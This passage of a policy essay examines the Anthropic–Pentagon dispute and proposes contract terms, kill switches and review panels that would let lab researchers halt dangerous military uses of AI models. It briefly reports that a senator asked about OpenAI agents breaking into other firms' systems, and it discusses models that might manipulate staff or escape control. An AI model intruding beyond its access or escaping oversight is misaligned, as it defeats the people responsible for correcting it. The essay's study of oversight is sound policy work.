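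Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei wrote in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The second is weaker than it looks because, according to Tillipman, the government usually interprets the law first and a contractor's challenge may take months or years. On a classified network, the people under surveillance may never learn that they have a case.

The third depends on whether the supplier is replaceable. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, objects to a "private veto over lawful operations". But Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic could not veto an operation by declining to take part. Its refusal would be much closer to a veto if no other model could do the work.

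On the fourth, Anthropic could not have switched off the models already in service, but the Department had a more reasonable complaint. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An urgent operation might then have had to wait for someone at the company to answer. This would be a "no go without consent" rule, which works badly when a decision is needed in minutes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

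The conclusion gives the Department a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but it does not justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it could rule out two uses without claiming to run the military:

1. A supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it is unfit for.
2. Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.
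3. AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.
4. Anthropic may therefore rule out both uses, even if they are lawful.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Anthropic has a strong claim to expertise on the second, because it trained the model and knows a great deal about how it fails. But the Department also tests each version before using it, and a commander might reasonably accept a failure rate in war that a company would not. A developer's warning that its product may kill the wrong people still deserves great weight, particularly since the developer loses a sale by giving it.

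The third premise is partly technical, since Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But whether the law should allow such surveillance is a political question, and an AI company has no special authority on it. In a January email, Amodei presented the proposed limits as advice about how the models behave. Anthropic also told the court that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values". Both can be true, but the Department has more reason to defer to Anthropic's advice about its models than to its values.

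However, Anthropic can turn down the work even if it is wrong about the law. AFPI accepts that a company may "decline its business" with the government. It objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a say over how the military uses them. That is a fair concern, but Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and the two sides could have parted on those terms. Most of the litigation was about the punishment that followed.

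### Rules made by contract

Tillipman thinks procurement contracts are a poor place to settle such questions. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so its limits disappear when the customer changes supplier. Officials and a company negotiate it without public debate and can rewrite it just as easily. Altman announced OpenAI's new surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on social media. Civilian agencies may soon face the same problem. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing requests based on a supplier's own policies.

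Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. A statute could bind the Department and all its suppliers, so the Department could no longer avoid a limit by switching from Claude to another model. Someone would still have to judge whether a model was reliable enough for a particular use, and legislators cannot do that case by case.

A public agency with its own AI engineers and security clearances could test models from every supplier against the same standard and stop a particular use across all of them. It would also meet each side's strongest objection, because it would answer to elected officials, unlike Anthropic, and would not be judging its own operations, unlike the Department.

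Such an agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff and would need a legal right to enter classified programmes. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss its head, as with any new AI regulator.

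## Terms that would give lab staff a working power to stop

Contracts are a poor substitute for a public agency with its own inspectors, but OpenAI and its customers could change theirs without waiting for Congress. Ten terms, each borrowed from another institution, would give a lab's safety researcher a realistic chance of stopping a dangerous use:

| Term | What it would require | Model |
|---|---|---|
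| Written triggers | Both sides list in advance the logged events that justify a stop | Stopping boundaries in drug trials |
| Provisional stop | The researcher can halt one use at once, pending a quick review | Swedish safety representatives |
| Technical control | The lab can block that use itself | Destruct systems at launch ranges |
| Raw logs | The researcher reads original records, not summaries | Live tracking data at launch ranges |
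| Separate reporting line | He answers to neither the sales team nor the customer | European data protection officers |
| Separate pay and promotion | Nobody responsible for the customer's account decides them | Pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment |
| Fixed rotation | Each posting has a set length, with a handover | Nuclear resident inspectors |
| Immunity | Neither side may punish or sue him for an honest stop | Swedish safety representatives |
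| Notice and review | He gets written reasons and a hearing before he loses his clearance | Clearance hearings for contractors' employees |
| Signed override | An official who continues anyway signs for it, and a public overseer gets a copy | British ministerial directions |

The evidence is strong for the Gujarat package as a whole but weak for the claim that rotation keeps inspectors objective. A better reason to fix the length of a posting is that neither the customer nor the sales team can then cut it short after an unwelcome stop.

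OpenAI could, on its own, change its reporting lines, pay and staff rotation, and promise not to punish its researchers for stopping a deployment in good faith. The other terms need the customer's agreement.

### Drafting the terms

A trigger for a stop should describe something that a second person can check in a log. It takes minutes to verify that "the model selected a named person for investigation and no official recorded a decision about that person", but people could disagree about what counts as "unsafe behaviour". No list of triggers will cover every danger, so the contract could also let each researcher make a few stops a year on judgement alone.

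The provisional stop needs a time limit that neither side can exploit. It could last until the customer asks for a review, and then for up to 24 hours while a panel decides, so the customer would gain nothing by delaying the request. The panel could have one member from each side and a cleared engineer whom both sides chose before the deployment began. Any two members could rule, so that neither side could stall.

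Narrow stops are technically possible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's whole account. The product also blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep running. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that software on the customer's own machines is harder to stop than a cloud service. On a closed military cloud, the researcher would need a switch inside the network, and the contract would have to let him use it without the customer's approval.

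Access to logs can be read-only. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that government inspectors inside AI companies read work logs, internal messages and records of computer use without having "the powers of an operator". Read-only access on a customer's network would partly address the government's fear that a developer's access endangers military systems, because the researcher could only read the records of what the model did, and his switch would affect only the model's answers.

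The reporting line has to lead to a duty officer whom researchers can reach by phone and who can act that day, as well as to a committee that reviews the case afterwards. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, but its public mandate is to make recommendations to the board. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned that the company's agents had broken into other firms' systems, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports early signs that the nonprofit meant to oversee the company may lack the staff and access it needs.

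Notice before a researcher loses his clearance is the hardest term to enforce, because a contract probably could not prevent an agency from suspending a clearance immediately on security grounds. The contract could provide that any stop he has ordered remains in force until another cleared researcher has examined it, which would remove one motive for excluding him.

### Existing proposals

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for letting junior staff halt AI work. The plan assumes that the US government has taken over the development of AI as capable as humans in every field. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might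 have to justify it in writing within the hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The project's board would make the final decision, and the technical team would have to show that it was safe to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power. A lab could instead let staff only request a pause, which a risk team would quickly review, but that might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes. She therefore considers an immediate halt the most cautious policy, and would limit sabotage by requiring senior approval after about an hour. This is a sensible compromise for a training run, which can usually resume where it left off, but a military customer in the middle of an operation could lose much more in that hour.

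Her plan also draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review a technical dispute. She would let a surrogate speak for the objector, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A dedicated channel can evidently speed up warnings, but recipients still have to act on them.

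OpenAI already has an internal procedure for suspected severe misalignment in its AI systems. In September, the company told 31 members of Congress that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert and that it is working towards fully automatic shutdown, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). A lab can therefore set a deadline in minutes, but this procedure is for a model that misbehaves, and a customer can also misuse a model that is working as intended.

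Legislators have focused on powers for governments. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require powerful systems to support throttling, suspension and complete shutdown. TechTarget reports that a revenue threshold of $500 million would probably limit the bill to major developers.

California's plan is broader. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to add rules to SB 53. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers would have to show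 that they can shut down their models. They would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, down from 15 days, and 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026).

The California recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help engineers at consulting companies who install a developer's model. The recommendations are not yet law. Like the federal bill, they are mainly designed for systems that are out of control, and would probably do little about an agency that uses a model that follows instructions to choose people to investigate.

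### One case under two contracts

In a hypothetical case, a military base's security office uses an OpenAI model on a classified cloud. Every evening at 18:00, the model ranks 4,000 named residents of nearby towns by how likely they seem to threaten the base. Software then opens investigations into the 40 highest-ranked residents not already under investigation, and no person checks the list. An OpenAI researcher with a security clearance notices this one Tuesday morning.

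It is unclear whether the published contract forbids this. The wording OpenAI released bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but the office would reply that its monitoring has limits. The contract also bars domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it, and the office's lawyers think the law does. OpenAI's July principles are a better basis for an objection. Under them, OpenAI does not support systems that "automatically trigger decisions with direct consequences" for an identifiable person's rights. One example it gives is an automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance. But the office could argue that a ranking is not a legal finding, and the principles are company policy.

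A cooperative commander would put someone in charge of checking the names that morning under either contract. Suppose this one refuses. The published terms leave most of the steps open, so the middle column shows only one plausible course of events:

| Time | Published terms | Proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | The researcher notices the ranking in a request that a classifier flagged | He finds it in the raw logs, which show no official's decision on any of the last 40 people |
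| 09:30 | He tells his manager at OpenAI, leaving out classified details | He calls the lab's cleared duty officer and cites the written trigger |
| 10:00 | The manager asks OpenAI's lawyers whether the use is allowed | The researcher blocks the ranking, and the office's other uses continue |
| 11:00 | He advises the commander to add human review, and she refuses | The commander and the lab's head of safety get his written reasons, and she asks for a review |
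| 15:00 | OpenAI is considering a change to its filters | The panel hears both sides |
| 18:00 | The software opens 40 more investigations | Nothing runs unless a senior official has signed an override |
| Wednesday 11:00 | OpenAI may still be deciding | The stop ends unless the panel has confirmed it |
| Record | The researcher's notes and some messages | The logs, his reasons, the panel's ruling and any signed override |

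Under the published terms, the commander does not need to override anyone, because the software is still running. If OpenAI takes a week to decide, the software will open 280 investigations in that time. OpenAI could act within hours instead, since it says it controls its filters. The blacked-out oversight section of its contract might also give the researcher more power than this example assumes.

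Under the proposed terms, the panel would probably tell the office to have an official review each name. At five minutes a name, 40 names would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is little work for keeping the program. But a tired official could approve all 40 in ten minutes. OpenAI's principles warn that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. The panel should therefore require a written reason for each investigation before it lets the ranking resume.

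The commander could not override the stop. A more senior official, named in the contract, could override it at any time by signing a statement with the researcher's objection attached. Copies would go to the Defense Department's inspector general and to members of Congress with the necessary access. If that official signed at 17:00, the software would open the same 40 investigations at 18:00, but the official would be accountable for them.

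### Objections

A wrong stop during an emergency could lead to deaths. Opponents of the federal bill have made a broader version of this argument, for example in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Suppose a model is helping to direct medical evacuations, and a researcher mistakes an unusual pattern for a fault and stops it. The best protection is a fast override. If an official can sign one in 15 minutes, the interruption is about 1% as long as a 24-hour stop, and human dispatchers may be able to cover the gap. The customer also keeps the final decision, so a commander never needs a company's permission to continue.

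For some uses, even 15 minutes is too long. The two sides could exempt those uses from provisional stops and instead require the researcher to approve each use before it begins and before each new version of the model is used. But a customer would then have a reason to call almost everything an emergency use. Officials also sign overrides more readily in a crisis, as British ministers did during the pandemic, so the terms would restrain them least when a mistake could do the most damage.

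A customer that dislikes the terms can buy from a supplier that does not insist on them, and can also prepare to do without any one supplier. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises companies to adopt a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design, so that their work continues if a vendor has to go offline. Such a design makes an honest mistake by the researcher less disruptive, but it also makes a forbidden task easier to move to another model.

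These terms ask for much less than a veto. A bank or hospital might even want them, because a narrow stop could save it from an expensive accident, and TechTarget recommends that technology managers consider intervention capabilities in their vendor contracts. The Department of War is less likely to accept them, since it excluded Anthropic over two restrictions and now has several suppliers on one portal. A single developer that demanded all ten terms might well lose the work, so the terms would have to apply to every supplier, through legislation or the Department's own purchasing rules.

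Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because inspectors general and some congressional staff already hold clearances. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* also calls for independent technical review bodies with cleared members. An ordinary clearance does not give access to every programme, so the contract should name at least one outside reader cleared for each programme before the model goes into use. Otherwise the override would go to someone who is not allowed to read it.

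But a reader with security clearance may be unable to do much with what he learns, as Senator Rockefeller found with the secret surveillance programme. An official will also worry less about a signature that only a few people may ever see than about one that voters can read about.

The last objection, that a public inspector would be better placed than a vendor's employee, is largely right. The employee has no public mandate and depends on a company that wants to keep the customer. Even outside auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The California recommendations suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

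A lab's researcher still has some advantages over a public inspector. He knows how the model fails, can compare its behaviour with that of other versions, and works for the company that runs the filters. The terms can also include both, with the researcher starting a stop and the inspector taking the neutral seat on the panel that reviews it. This would work best when the customer is a private company. When the customer is the federal government, the inspector may answer to the same president as the official who wants to continue, and the researcher may be the only person involved whom the president cannot dismiss.
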